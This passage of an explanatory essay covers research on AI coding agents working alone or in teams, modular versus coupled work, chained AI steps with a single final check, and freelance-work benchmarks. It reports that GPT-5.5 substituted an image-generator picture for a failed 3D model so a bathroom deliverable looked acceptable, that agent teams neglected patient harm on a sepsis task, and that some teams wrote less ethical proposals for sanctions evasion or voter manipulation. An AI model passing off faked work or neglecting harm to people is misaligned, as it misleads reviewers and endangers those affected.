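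Stronger models seem to cope better with changes that spread across a program. *Architecture-Aware Multi-Design Generation for Repository-Level Feature Addition* (2026) reports that a new method using 2025 models succeeded on up to 57% of changes confined to one file but only 19% of those involving several. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) finds that success still falls as agents edit more files, but less steeply for newer models. The number of files is a crude measure of coupling, since correcting the same spelling mistake in ten files is easy. Still, the smaller decline for newer models suggests that coupling is not a fixed barrier.

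Even a very capable model can't guess a random number, and in the withholding experiment strong and weak models lost almost exactly the same share of the tests. A better model can notice that something is missing, look for it and ask. Opus reported the problem every time, so missing information may increasingly lead to questions and searching instead of wrong answers. That would help whoever has to check the work, although somebody would still have to be able to answer the questions.

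An agent has also succeeded on at least one very tightly coupled job. *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* (Abenhaïm, 2026) describes a program of 717,000 lines that relied throughout on a panel staying open while an AI system wrote its reply. The agent changed 189 files to remove that assumption, so that a user could close the panel and later return to the same reply. The job took three days and cost $2,430. Abenhaïm had thought it practically impossible to do in small steps. He wrote a specification first, but he had no existing tests of the new behaviour, and nobody reviewed the code. The agent evidently found enough of the dependencies to make the feature work, but any it missed that affect something else may go unnoticed until a user runs into them.

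## What happens when one job is divided among several agents?

Products such as Codex and Claude Code let a main agent give parts of a job to subagents. The main agent usually divides the job itself, soon after it first sees the work. Teams of agents therefore help show whether a job has to be divided before agents receive it.

Teams of agents can do large jobs, such as the 100,000-line C compiler that 16 Claude agents wrote in parallel. But teams cost more than a single agent, and the small experiment by Mohammadi and colleagues gave tentative evidence that splitting tightly coupled work does harm.

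### A small gain at several times the cost

In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Zhiheng Lyu, Chengyu Yin and Lingming Zhang asked agents in Codex to build whole programs. One agent did each job alone, and then a main agent did it with permission to start subagents when they seemed useful. The researchers drew 30 tasks at random from each of two benchmarks. NL2Repo gives the agent a written description of a Python library to build. ProgramBench gives it documentation for a program it must rebuild and a working copy that it can run but can't look inside. The score is the share of hidden tests that the finished program passes.

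| Benchmark and model | Single agent | With subagents | Cost of team ÷ cost of single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| NL2Repo, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.7% | 70.6% | 3.8 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.2% | 77.4% | 3.2 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6 Sol | 69.5% | 71.0% | 3.1 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6.1 Sol | 79.5% | 84.2% | 2.6 |

These gains are small compared with the variation between identical runs. When GPT-5.6 Sol did a ProgramBench task twice with the same setup, its two scores differed by about 7 points on average, and on 10 of the 30 tasks, repeating the comparison changed the winner. More than half of GPT-6.1 Sol's gain came from one task, on which the single agent passed 13% of the tests and the team passed 88%. At equal cost, the single agent did at least as well as the team.

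Teams of agents made faster early progress than single agents only where modules could be tested separately. After five minutes on NL2Repo, teams passed 47% of the tests and single agents passed 17%. NL2Repo's tests check each module separately, so a module can pass as soon as a subagent has written it. On ProgramBench, neither teams nor single agents passed any tests in the first five minutes, and they were still about level after 20 minutes. ProgramBench's tests run the whole program, so none can pass until an agent writes the file that joins the modules, and a team's main agent usually wrote that file later than a single agent did.

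A smaller trial with Claude Code and the model Opus 5.5 had similar results. On ten ProgramBench tasks, the team scored 95.5% and the single agent 90.7%, but the team cost 3.1 times as much. On ten NL2Repo tasks, the team did no better than the single agent.

### Three explanations for the gain

On ProgramBench, subagents helped more with hard tasks than with easy ones. Lyu and colleagues offer three explanations: teams check their work more, each subagent starts with an empty conversation, and teams write more modular code. They tested extra checking and empty conversations by giving each to a single agent, but they only observed that teams' code was more modular.

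A single agent often stopped as soon as its own tests passed. When rebuilding atlas, a database tool, GPT-5.6 Sol stopped after passing 47% of the hidden tests when working alone, and reached 77% with subagents. The researchers added one sentence to the single agent's instructions, telling it to try out every part of the original program before writing anything, and it reached 75%. Across 16 hard tasks, subagents added 8.8 points on average at nearly four times the cost, while the added sentence gained 6.7 points at one and a half times the cost. A few tasks account for most of the 6.7 points; the median gain from the sentence was only 1.3 points, against 4.9 for subagents.

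The two newer models didn't check more when they got the extra sentence, so the experiment doesn't explain why they still gained from subagents. Lyu and colleagues argue that newer models need subagents less because they already check more. The average gain on the 16 tasks fell with each generation, from 8.8 to 6.0 to 2.8 points. But on the ten of those tasks that were also in the random sample, the median gain rose from 2.0 to 5.6 to 8.4. This trend is a poor basis for prediction because its direction depends on the choice of tasks and averages.

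To test the effect of an empty conversation, the researchers chose three hard tasks and told agents to keep working for up to 20 hours. Once a single agent's progress had slowed, they either let it continue or gave its code to a new session with an empty conversation, which they cleared again every three hours. The new session improved faster in the first hour in all six comparisons, but finished clearly ahead in only one. In that one, GPT-6.1 Sol was rebuilding delta, a tool for viewing the differences between files. The continuing session spent its first hour on syntax highlighting, the one unfinished item in its notes, and six hours later it passed no additional tests. A new team of agents that started from the same code did no better than the new sessions at equal cost. Subagents' benefit from starting with an empty conversation therefore has little to do with how the work is divided,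 since a user can get it by restarting one agent.

The evidence about modular code also comes mainly from delta. GPT-5.6 Sol working alone put all 7,728 lines in one file, while the team wrote 22 files, the largest with 12% of the lines. Delta was the only task on which the team finished clearly ahead at equal cost with both the oldest and the newest model, and giving the single GPT-5.6 Sol agent an empty conversation did not close the gap. Modularity may therefore be a cause, but the evidence is weak. Each comparison had one run per setup, and on another task the single agent also wrote one file and did about as well as the team. On delta, the team passed 165 tests that the single agent failed. For 61 of them, the single agent either took more than four hours to first compare the feature with the original program or never did so, which again suggests that checking was a cause.

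Agents working alone are also dividing their code more. In the long runs, a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent typically wrote its program as one file, while a single GPT-6.1 Sol agent typically used 21. Teams went from 20 files to 26 over the same generations, and the human originals typically had 99. The increase for single agents suggests that newer agents divide work without being told to and without colleagues who need the division, although more files don't guarantee weaker coupling, as the tidy folders that Baldwin and colleagues examined showed.

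### What falls between the agents

Some failures happened because the main agent left something out of the interface. In an extra trial, GPT-5.6 Sol rebuilt the interpreter for Lua, a programming language. The main agent wrote the core and gave each of nine standard libraries to a subagent. The libraries passed a few tests that the single agent's program failed, but 76 other tests passed only in the single agent's version. Of those, 69 needed the call stack, the interpreter's running record of which functions have called which. Two of the libraries need access to that record, and no agent had provided it. The single agent didn't need to foresee this connection because it had everything in one file. This is a clear case of premature modularisation, but with only one run each, the trial can't show how often it happens.

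Agents in the long team runs also broke code that had worked. As with single agents, most of the breakages with an identifiable cause (15 of 22) came from edits to code that every input passes through. In 14 of those 15 cases, the agent tested its edit but missed the problem because none of its tests used an input that the edit now rejected.

One of these teams was rebuilding a compiler for Solidity, a language for programs that run on blockchains. The main agent added a rule that rejected any quotation followed by a line break, which every import line contains. It then ran 27 checks, all on one-line programs, so they missed the error. The division into modules doesn't fully explain the error, since the agent that made the edit was responsible for the whole program. The error also wasn't the main reason this team scored below the single agent. At the end, the single agent's program passed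 434 tests that the team's program failed, and the team's program had never passed 296 of those, even before the edit. With Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, the team did better than the single agent on the same compiler.

In *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) looked at coordination failures on a larger scale. They read the records of 1,062 runs in which Codex, Claude Code or Kimi Code could start subagents, and labelled 804 failures in 650 of the runs. The table lists the three largest groups of failures and the three that concern missing instructions or boundaries.

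| Failure | Share of all failures |
|---|---|
| Agents changed the same or related files without coordinating | 26.5% |
| Some agents had too much work, or the main agent started too many | 20.6% |
| Work started, stopped or arrived at the wrong time | 20.6% |
| A subagent didn't receive all the requirements for its part | 2.9% |
| Nobody was responsible for a necessary part | 2.0% |
| Related parts had no agreed interface | 0.6% |

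Only five of the 804 failures (0.6%) were missing interfaces. In one, a subagent wrote a function that returned file permissions as a number, while another wrote tests that expected text such as "755". When the main agent combined the two parts, it found nine failing tests and had to reconcile the code with the tests. A gap like the one in Lua is probably harder to spot in a record than an overwritten file, so the true share may be higher. Even so, most of the trouble came from poor management of work that agents could reasonably share. Separate copies of the files and realistic deadlines would have prevented much of it.

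Kimi Code's attempt to rebuild seqtk, a tool for processing genetic sequences, shows how a highly modular job can fail when it is divided among agents. The main agent wrote the common code and assigned 20 subagents to write 22 separate commands. The subagents all started within 11 seconds. The main agent then waited for every one of them to finish, assuming they could take two hours, although the whole task was limited to 40 minutes. Only two had reported back when time ran out. Some commands were missing, nobody had tested the combined program, and it passed 92 of 440 tests.

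### Dividing a program along its dependencies

Main agents in these products divide jobs by judgement. Yang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *When Parallelism Pays Off*, calculate the division instead. Their system, Co-Coder, looks for the division P that minimises

T(P) = W(P) + α × C(P).

W(P) is the time taken by the longest chain of tasks that must happen one after another, including tasks that wait because their agent is busy. C(P) is the overhead of passing information between agents, and α sets how much that overhead matters compared with time.

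A wedding is again a simple example, with α set to 1. The guest list, seating plan, menu and shopping list each take ten minutes to write. Whoever writes the seating plan needs the guest list, which takes six minutes to explain to someone new. Whoever writes the shopping list needs the menu, which also takes six minutes to explain, and the number of guests, which takes one.

| Division | Longest chain | Explaining | Total |
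|---|---|---|---|
| One person does everything | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Four people do one task each | 20 | 13 | 33 |
| One does guests and seating, the other menu and shopping | 20 | 1 | 21 |
| One does guests and menu, the other seating and shopping | 30 | 13 | 43 |

Two people finish a job in about half the time one person would take if the work is divided in the right place, and take longer than one person if it isn't.

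Co-Coder applies this to software that nobody has written yet. A language model reads the requirements and drafts a blueprint that lists each file, its functions and the other files it will use. Co-Coder turns the blueprint into a graph that links each file to the files it will use, and gives more weight to links between files that share more names.

Co-Coder then sets aside the files with the most links. A file that more than 40% of the others depend on gets its own group, so that no agent has to finish other work before starting it. Files that depend on more than 40% of the others go into one group, whose agent assembles the program. Co-Coder groups the rest with the Infomap algorithm, which models a walker who moves at random from file to file and follows heavy links more often than light ones. The walker tends to stay within certain sets of files, and each set becomes a group. Finally,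 Co-Coder removes some files that nothing else in their group needs, so that other agents can write them in parallel.

An agent starts each file as soon as the files it depends on are ready. When all the files exist, a lead agent runs the tests and sends each failure to the agent that owns the faulty file.

Yang and colleagues tried this on 28 Python projects. The averages for the 18 larger ones were:

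| Method | Tests passed | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 20.1% | 46 minutes | $1.03 |
| One agent per file | 23.3% | 30 minutes | $1.65 |
| Claude Code's own teams | 16.3% | 11 minutes | $0.38 |
| Co-Coder | 34.1% | 22 minutes | $0.67 |

On the ten smaller projects, Co-Coder passed 68.1% of the tests and the single agent passed 56.8%. All four methods used the same blueprints, so the blueprint alone doesn't explain the difference. But Yang and colleagues didn't test Co-Coder's steps separately, and the enforced order of work or the repairs at the end may have mattered as much as the grouping. They used GPT-5 mini, a small model from 2025, throughout. Claude Code wasn't built for that model, so the third row is weak evidence about it.

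Co-Coder's advantage over a single agent was larger on projects with more links per file. The comparison is between two ways of doing the same project, so this means that the choice of boundaries matters more when there are more links to cut, not that coupled projects are easier for agents. The pattern has a limit, because if almost every file depends on every other, Co-Coder puts them all in one group and a single agent does the work. Yang and colleagues left the project with the most links per file, the web framework Flask, out of this calculation because every method failed all of its tests.

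These results count against the claim that the division must exist beforehand, at least for small programs. A language model drafted the parts and their links, and a calculation then found usable boundaries. However, the graph contains only the links in the blueprint, so if the blueprint had omitted Lua's call stack, Co-Coder would have cut the same connection with no sign that it existed.

### Which jobs gain from a team?

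Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team on six benchmarks. They gave each team the same total number of steps as a single agent, so a team couldn't win just by doing more work. In financial analysis, where agents can search news and company filings in parallel, a team with a coordinator scored 63% on average, compared with 35% for a single agent. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent.

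To make a wall out of a stone called diorite, for example, an agent has to look up the recipe, place the blocks and craft the wall. The team sent one agent to research the recipe, which was available instantly, and another to check an inventory that everyone could already see, so only the third agent did anything necessary. In Thompson's terms, using a team improved results on pooled work but worsened them on sequential work.

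Kim and colleagues report that errors grew by a factor of 17.2 in teams whose members worked independently and 4.4 in teams with a coordinator. These factors are estimates of the extra work that coordination failures caused, based on the text the agents produced. The share of tasks that failed rose much less, by a factor of about 1.1 to 1.3.

They also found that teams tended to do worse on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time. This threshold is probably not fixed. The strongest models they tested were from 2025, and the teams that Lyu and colleagues studied did slightly better than single agents that already passed most of the tests, although those teams were also allowed to spend more.

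Dividing a job among agents seems to work better when the job is large. Li and colleagues ran 354 tasks with and without subagents. On 100 small repairs from SWE-bench Verified, allowing subagents cut Claude Code's successes from 83 to 59 and Kimi Code's from 77 to 59, while Codex stayed at 71. On four benchmarks of longer work, the average change in tests passed rose with program size, from a loss of 8.3 points on the smallest programs to a gain of 4.3 on the largest. A small repair has little to divide, and agents can waste much of their time dividing it anyway. Teams were slower than single agents on average in 14 of 15 combinations of product and benchmark.

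Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, compared teams with single agents on all 200 ProgramBench tasks. The teams did better but cost three to seven times as much, and their gains were largest on easy tasks. Lyu and colleagues, using the same benchmark and model, found larger gains on hard tasks. ProgramBench bases difficulty largely on the size of the original program, so Lyu and colleagues' results are consistent with those of Li and colleagues, and the larger gains on easy tasks need explaining.

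The reason may be how persistent the single agents were. In the experiments by Samway and colleagues, single agents used their tools only about 20 times per task, at a medium reasoning setting. In those by Lyu and colleagues, they worked for 39 minutes on average, at a higher setting. An agent that stops very early leaves easy tests for a team to pass, whereas a more persistent agent has probably passed them already. If so, both studies found that a team helps most when a single agent stops too soon, which has more to do with checking than with modularity.

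Samway and colleagues also varied which part of the work the lead agent handed over. When subagents only explored the original program and planned, and the lead wrote all the code, the team did as well as when it used subagents at every stage, at half the cost. With a weaker model exploring, the team got 47.5% of the gain of an all-strong team for 13.9% of the extra cost. When the weaker model wrote the code, the team did worse than the strong agent alone. Beyond four subagents, adding more to write code didn't improve results further and left the lead with more files to combine.

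On Commit0-Lite, a set of 16 Python libraries, delegating the code-writing worked best. Each task starts with a skeleton that names the files and functions but leaves them empty, so the work is already divided. On tasks that nobody had divided beforehand, it was better to delegate the search for what the parts should do. Of all the results on teams, this contrast is the most direct support for the idea that a prior division matters. The support is still thin, because Commit0-Lite has few tasks, agents do nearly all of them well, and the benchmark also gives agents the tests, which may have helped as much as the skeleton.

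Letting the agents talk to each other didn't make up for the lack of a division of the work. When Samway and colleagues let every agent message the others, strong teams scored about the same and weak ones lost 4 to 7 points. Most messages were reports to the lead, which would have received each subagent's results anyway. In the model by Agrawal and colleagues, communication lets interdependent firms gain most from AI, but they assume that messages give the recipient new information.

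### Who looks after the whole?

A team of agents can divide a task well and still neglect anything that falls outside every agent's part. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared a single Claude agent with a team of one manager and eight coders. The main task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, sending one home costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less.

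The program can't meet both the safety target and the cost target. The test group has 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, and the program must treat at least 27 of those 28 to be safe enough. That costs $1,445 per patient even if it treats nobody unnecessarily, so the agents have to choose how much safety to give up for savings. The safety score is the share of sepsis cases the program catches. A program that treats everyone would score perfectly, so a low score reflects the agents' choices as well as their skill. Srinivasan and colleagues used the single agent's choice as the standard.

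Teams caught fewer cases than single agents did. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the strongest model; about 35 for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6; and 5 or less for two weaker models. On a second task, a news recommender that had to balance readership against misinformation, the gap was smallest for Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and 12 to 17 points for the other four models. A company can't infer how safely a team will act on a job from how the model acts when working alone, or from how a team acts on a different job.

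Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. They had a language model read each run's records and note whether any agent tested the complete program on real data, noticed harm to patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did each of these less often. On the sepsis task, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average, but only 4 points higher after adjusting for these behaviours, which together account for 84% of the gap. Teams behaved similarly on the recommender, but their behaviour consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

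These are statistical associations. The language model that labelled the records also had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its labels, although it had to support each one with a quotation. The explanation is still plausible. A coder who ignores everything outside the assigned module is following the modular approach, and no single module determines whether the program catches enough sepsis cases.

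Several obvious remedies didn't reliably work. Reviewers for each part didn't close the gap, even when told to consider the safety of the whole system. Neither did telling every coder to take personal responsibility for safety, or requiring coders to report concerns to the manager. A group chat helped somewhat with the two strongest models.

The best remedy was for the manager to write down the safety requirements before dividing the work and to make one coder the safety lead, responsible for making the complete program safe and allowed to change any file. On the sepsis task, this brought teams back to the level of single agents with every model. On the recommender, it brought them within a few points, except for Opus 4.6 teams, which stayed 8 points behind. Appointing a lead without writing down the requirements worked less consistently. Writing down the requirements without appointing a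 lead helped modestly and didn't lead to more testing of the complete program, so it probably worked by making each coder more cautious.

Srinivasan and colleagues found something similar when agents wrote consulting proposals, some for clients who wanted to evade sanctions or manipulate voters. With Opus 4.1, teams wrote less ethical proposals than a single agent. Adding an ethics lead from outside the normal chain of command reversed this, and adding a safety document helped further. Most of the other models had smaller gaps between teams and single agents, and all the experiments used Claude models, so it isn't clear how well the remedy would work elsewhere.

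The safety lead worked by undoing part of the division, since one agent again had to run the complete program and could change any part of it. A person doing that job would need to understand how all eight modules behave together, which is much of the knowledge that dividing the work was supposed to make unnecessary.

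## Outside software, does AI take over work that was already divided?

Researchers can trace many of the dependencies in a program by reading its code. Most other work has no such record, and nobody seems to have measured how much the parts of ordinary jobs depend on each other and then tracked which parts AI took over. The evidence is less direct and comes from data on where people use AI, tests of agents on freelance jobs, and a survey of American manufacturing in the 1890s. There is also an economic argument that dividing work into small, separately checked pieces can be a mistake, because one check can sometimes cover several steps.

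### One check for several steps

Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, treat a job as a fixed sequence of steps. A person can do a step by hand, or give it to AI and check the result. The person can also give AI several consecutive steps, which the researchers call an *AI chain*, and check only the last output. For example, a data scientist might have AI find the data, run the analysis and write a report, and then read only the report.

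Suppose an agent counts the replies to a wedding invitation, works out how much food the guests need, and writes the order to the caterer. It gets each step right with probability q, and its failures are independent. Each attempt takes 15 minutes of a person's time, including a check that is never wrong. If the check finds an error, the agent redoes whatever the check covered.

A single step needs 1/q attempts on average, so checking the three steps separately takes 3 × 15/q = 45/q minutes. A chain succeeds with probability q³, because all three steps must succeed, so it takes 15/q³ minutes. The chain is quicker when q² is greater than 1/3, which means q is above about 0.58.

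| Chance that each step succeeds | Three separate checks | One check at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90 minutes | 120 minutes |
| 58% | 78 minutes | 77 minutes |
| 80% | 56 minutes | 29 minutes |
| 95% | 47 minutes | 17.5 minutes |

In a longer job with steps that succeed 95% of the time, the quickest plan is to check only once every 19 or 20 steps, even though more than 60% of attempts would then fail. That is a good reason to doubt the model's assumptions. Checking 20 steps probably takes longer than checking one. Demirer and colleagues accept this, but argue that a chain still saves time if the extra checking takes less time than the added step would take on its own. In the wedding example, at 95% reliability, each of the two added steps would have to lengthen the final check by almost 13 minutes before separate checks became quicker. Retries also help less than they do in the model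 if an agent that misunderstood its instructions misunderstands them again.

A chain can include a step that AI does badly. In one of the paper's examples, AI succeeds at the middle step of three only 30% of the time, and a person would do that step faster. The first step takes a person 25 units of time, but AI nearly always gets it right, and checking the last output takes only four units. Giving each step to whoever does it faster takes 35.4 units. Chaining all three takes 15.6 because nobody has to spend 25 units on the first step, even though about three-quarters of the attempts fail.

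The order of the steps matters too. Demirer and colleagues compare two arrangements of the same four steps, two of which AI does fairly well and two badly. If the two kinds alternate, AI isn't worth using, and a person does everything in 28 units of time. If the two steps that AI does fairly well are next to each other, one check covers both, and the total falls to about 24.

A chain of steps looks like a module to the person who checks it. They see its inputs and outputs, and nobody has to agree on interfaces between the steps inside. If the model is right, AI can take over a chain of tightly coupled steps that no one has ever divided, provided the chain ends in something a person can check. An existing division of the work would then matter mainly at the start and end of the chain.

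A second version of the model includes interfaces between people and also lets firms redraw jobs. Passing work to someone else takes time, but less at what Demirer and colleagues call natural seams, such as a finished design or a signed-off specification. In an example with three tasks, the firm gives each task to a different worker if hand-offs take no time. If handing over the first task takes three times as long as doing it, one worker does the first two tasks. AI can make broad jobs cheaper by reducing the skill they need, and narrow jobs cheaper by speeding up hand-offs, so the model doesn't predict whether jobs will become broader or narrower. This version comes closest to a theory of modularity, but Demirer and colleagues test only the version with fixed jobs.

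### When the final check misses an error

The model assumes that the person always recognises a failed chain. Suppose the agent miscounts the replies and orders food for 84 guests when 94 are coming. The order is clear and the quantities are right for 84, so somebody who reads only the order will probably approve it. Somebody who checked the first step would have compared the count with the replies.

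At 95% reliability per step, about 14% of attempts at the three-step chain contain an error. If the final check catches only half of these, the person accepts 93% of attempts, and the average time per order falls from 17.5 minutes to about 16. But about one accepted order in 13 is wrong. A company that measured only staff time would therefore record the worse check as an improvement.

If separate checks also missed half the errors, about 7.5% of finished orders would be wrong, compared with 7.7% for the chain, so they would be hardly any safer. The chain is riskier than separate checks when errors are easier to notice at the step where they happen, as with the miscounted replies. If separate checks would catch everything, the chain saves 31 minutes per order but lets through an error 7.7% of the time. That is worthwhile only if an undetected error costs less than about seven hours of staff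 time, and leaving ten wedding guests without food may well cost more. Nobody would discover the mistake until the guests sat down, and this kind of delay makes verification expensive in the model by Catalini and colleagues.

Nobody checks the inner steps of a chain, so how hard a step is to check doesn't affect whether it is included as one. This widens what AI can take over, but it also means that firms can delegate steps they have no way of checking without ever having to consider whether they could check them.

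### Do people use AI for runs of steps?

To compare the model with actual AI use, Demirer and colleagues used the tasks of 872 occupations from O*NET, a US database of what workers do. Human raters had already judged whether a language model could at least halve the time each task takes, and a study of conversations with Anthropic's Claude showed which tasks people use it for. O*NET doesn't list tasks in the order workers do them, so the researchers asked a language model for the most reasonable order.

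They also used 525 groups of business processes, such as procurement and order management, whose steps practitioners had documented in order. The steps had no information about AI, so they gave each one the labels of the O*NET task with the most similar description, if the match was close enough.

The steps people used AI for came in runs that averaged 1.45 steps in the occupations and 1.16 in the business processes. Both averages are higher than a random order would produce, as the model predicts. But they also mean that at least 55% of the runs in the occupations and 84% in the business processes were a single step, which is too short to save any checks.

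People are also more likely to use AI for a step if they use it for the step just before or after. In the simplest comparison, each neighbouring step done with AI raises the chance by 11 percentage points. The figure is 4 to 6 points in stricter comparisons, which allow for differences between groups of occupations or compare similar tasks in different occupations. That is fairly large, given that people use AI for only 13% of the O*NET tasks. Steps two places away made no clear difference in the stricter comparisons, which counts against the simplest alternative explanation, that people in some occupations use AI more for everything.

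The last prediction is that people will use AI less when the steps it can do are scattered. Demirer and colleagues measured scatter by counting how many tasks would remain if each unbroken run of AI-suitable steps became one task. If a job has five steps and AI could do two that are side by side, four tasks remain, but if the two are apart, all five do. In the business processes, more scatter went with less AI use, even among processes with the same share of suitable steps. An increase of one standard deviation in scatter went with a decrease of 0.26 to 0.35 standard deviations in AI use. In the occupations, they found no clear effect but couldn't rule out a modest one.

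Demirer and colleagues suggest that the effect appears in the business processes because practitioners recorded the real order of the steps. That is plausible, but the business-process data also have the least reliable labels. Neighbouring steps often have similar descriptions, so they may match the same O*NET task and receive the same labels, which would produce runs of identical labels however people use AI. In the occupation data, the language model may have put similar tasks together when it ordered them. Ten other prompts gave much the same results, and the method recovered known sequences fairly well, so the order is probably not arbitrary.

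The researchers describe all these results as associations, not causal effects. The data also don't show whether anybody gave AI two neighbouring steps in one request, or checked only the second. Steps can also be next to each other in a sequence without being coupled. Booking the band and ordering the cake may be neighbours on a wedding planner's list, although neither affects the other. The results suggest that a step's surroundings matter as well as the step itself, but they can't show whether AI use follows module boundaries.

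### Freelance jobs as ready-made packages

Freelance work provides a different test, because a client who posts a job has usually separated it from the rest of their work, much as firms do when they outsource modular components. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collects 240 projects that professionals had already completed, including animations, floor plans and data analyses. Each comes with a brief, the files needed and the professional's version. Half of them took the professional more than 11.5 hours. Reviewers judge whether an AI agent's version is at least as good as the professional's and would satisfy a reasonable client.

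In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. By July 2026, the best result was 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported 41.3% for the company's new model and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Some of the increase up to July came from better working conditions in the later tests, which gave agents up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent to criticise their work.

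The projects did not become easier to separate from other work during this time, since Mazeika and colleagues had included only self-contained work that needed no contact with the client. Being separate from other work was therefore not enough to make a job delegable in 2025, and the progress since then is due to better agents and tools.

The scores also suggest that length is a poor guide to which packaged jobs an agent can do. When the Center for AI Safety grouped projects by how long they had taken a professional, success rates were flat or rose slightly with length. So if modular jobs turn out to be easier for agents, it is less likely to be just because they are shorter.

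Coupling inside the projects caused a minority of the failures in 2025. Reviewers found inconsistencies in about 15% of the agents' deliverables, such as a house that looked different from one view to the next. They found poor quality in 46%, missing or unfinished parts in 36%, and corrupted files in 18%. Some deliverables had more than one of these problems.

### Packaged work can be hard to check

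Freelance projects can be hard to check even though they have clear boundaries. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that a deliverable could meet every item and still fall below professional standards, especially in design. They had three people judge each deliverable as a whole instead.

A judgement took 11 minutes on average, far less than doing the work. But the reviewers could compare the agent's version with a professional's, and a client who delegates a new job has no such comparison. Reviewers agreed with each other 94% of the time, but two people who each approved 2.5% of deliverables at random would agree 95% of the time, because both would reject nearly everything. The researchers' own checks are more reassuring. They re-examined every approved deliverable, and found no wrongly rejected work in a sample of 50 projects.

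Replacing the human reviewers with an AI agent worked badly. The Center for AI Safety adjusted an automated judge until it matched human verdicts on older AI models, then used it on two newer ones. The judge approved 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while people approved 6.3% and 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to redesign a bathroom and deliver both a 3D model and realistic pictures of it. Its 3D model was crude and misshapen, so it made an attractive picture with an image generator instead. The picture looked fine on its own, and a reviewer could detect the fake only by comparing it with the 3D model.

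The bathroom project was separate from the client's other work, but its picture and model still had to match. Separating a job from other work doesn't help with managing the dependencies between its parts, or with judging whether a design is good.

### Simple jobs with simple checks

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), who work for the freelance marketplace Upwork, tested agents on easier work in *UpBench*. They chose 322 simple, clearly defined jobs that freelancers had completed for a fixed price. Experts wrote 5 to 20 criteria for each job and were told to make each one objective and checkable within a minute or two. An agent counted as completing a job only if it met every criterion marked critical or important. The table shows the share of jobs each model completed at the first attempt.

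| Type of work | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web, mobile and software development | 68% | 58% | 53% |
| Data science and analytics | 64% | 57% | 50% |
| Engineering and architecture | 56% | 33% | 30% |
| Writing | 51% | 4% | 14% |
| Sales and marketing | 32% | 17% | 7% |
| Accounting and consulting | 31% | 15% | 21% |
| Administrative support | 21% | 6% | 6% |
| Translation | 17% | 25% | 8% |

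These are 2025 models with very few tools, and some categories are small (translation has only 12 jobs), so the exact figures are weak evidence about current agents. The spread is more informative, because success ranged from 4% to 68% even though every job was simple, separate from other work, and had criteria that people could check quickly.

The agents couldn't search the web, which may explain part of the spread. *What Your Agents Can't Finish Without You*, from People Managing People, describes one of Upwork's published sample jobs, which asked for two to four marketing contacts at each company in a spreadsheet. The brief was clear and the result was easy to check, but the job required information the agent wasn't given, and the agent failed it both alone and with an expert's guidance. Finding contacts is a common kind of sales job on Upwork, so the lack of web search may partly explain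 the low scores in that category.

The same experiment casts doubt on the chain model's assumption about retries. Claude completed 40% of all jobs at the first attempt. When it tried failed jobs again with feedback from an expert, it completed only 23% of them, probably because many were jobs it couldn't do at all. Retrying such jobs until something passes is much less attractive, because the person keeps checking work that never succeeds. Yi and colleagues didn't let agents retry without feedback, so it isn't clear how much the experts helped.

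### Packaging or ease of measurement?

Perhaps AI does best wherever success is easy to measure, whether or not the work is modular. Developers can train a model on a task by rewarding correct results, and an agent can improve its own work if a test reveals the errors, but both require some way to recognise success. Andrew Rabinovich, who leads AI at Upwork, estimates that more than 90% of the work there is qualitative, and he told People Managing People that checking such work reliably is a largely unsolved problem.

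Some of the evidence fits the idea that agents do better when their work is easy to check. In UpBench, average success rates were highest in software and data science, where an agent can often run its work to check it. An earlier benchmark, *Can AI Freelancers Compete?* (2025), turned freelance job postings into unambiguous tasks that a program could mark, and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model even then, completed about 79% of them. But those tasks were also simpler than real jobs and fitted into a single exchange, so easy marking can't fully explain the result.

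Other evidence fits less well with the measurement explanation, which predicts that agents should do worst on matters of taste. In the first Remote Labor Index tests, the few projects that agents completed to a professional standard were mostly creative ones, such as sound effects, advertisements and logos. This is only a handful of projects, though, because the best success rate was 2.5%.

People Managing People concludes from the low scores in administrative work that agents tend to succeed at tasks that are easy to check, but not necessarily at tasks that are easy to describe. UpBench is poor evidence for this because its administrative jobs, like all its others, had objective criteria that could be checked quickly. An agent can get a spreadsheet wrong even when anyone could see the mistake.

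The article usefully suggests sorting jobs by whether there is an objective check and whether the work stays within one function. Comparing all four combinations would help separate measurability from modularity. But UpBench reports its results by type of work, and it left out the complex jobs that Upwork describes as the vast majority on its platform. Until someone makes the comparison, measurability has somewhat better support as an explanation for why agents do well on some packaged jobs and badly on others. These benchmarks contain no unpackaged jobs, so they don't show that packaging is unimportant.

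The two explanations may also work together. In an AI chain, only the final output has to be easy to check. A company might therefore use AI for a long series of steps that nobody could judge individually, if the last one produces a number that has to match the bank statement. The way the work is divided would determine where the series can end, but whether it is safe to end there would depend on how much the final check reveals about the earlier steps.

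### Did machines take over divided work first?

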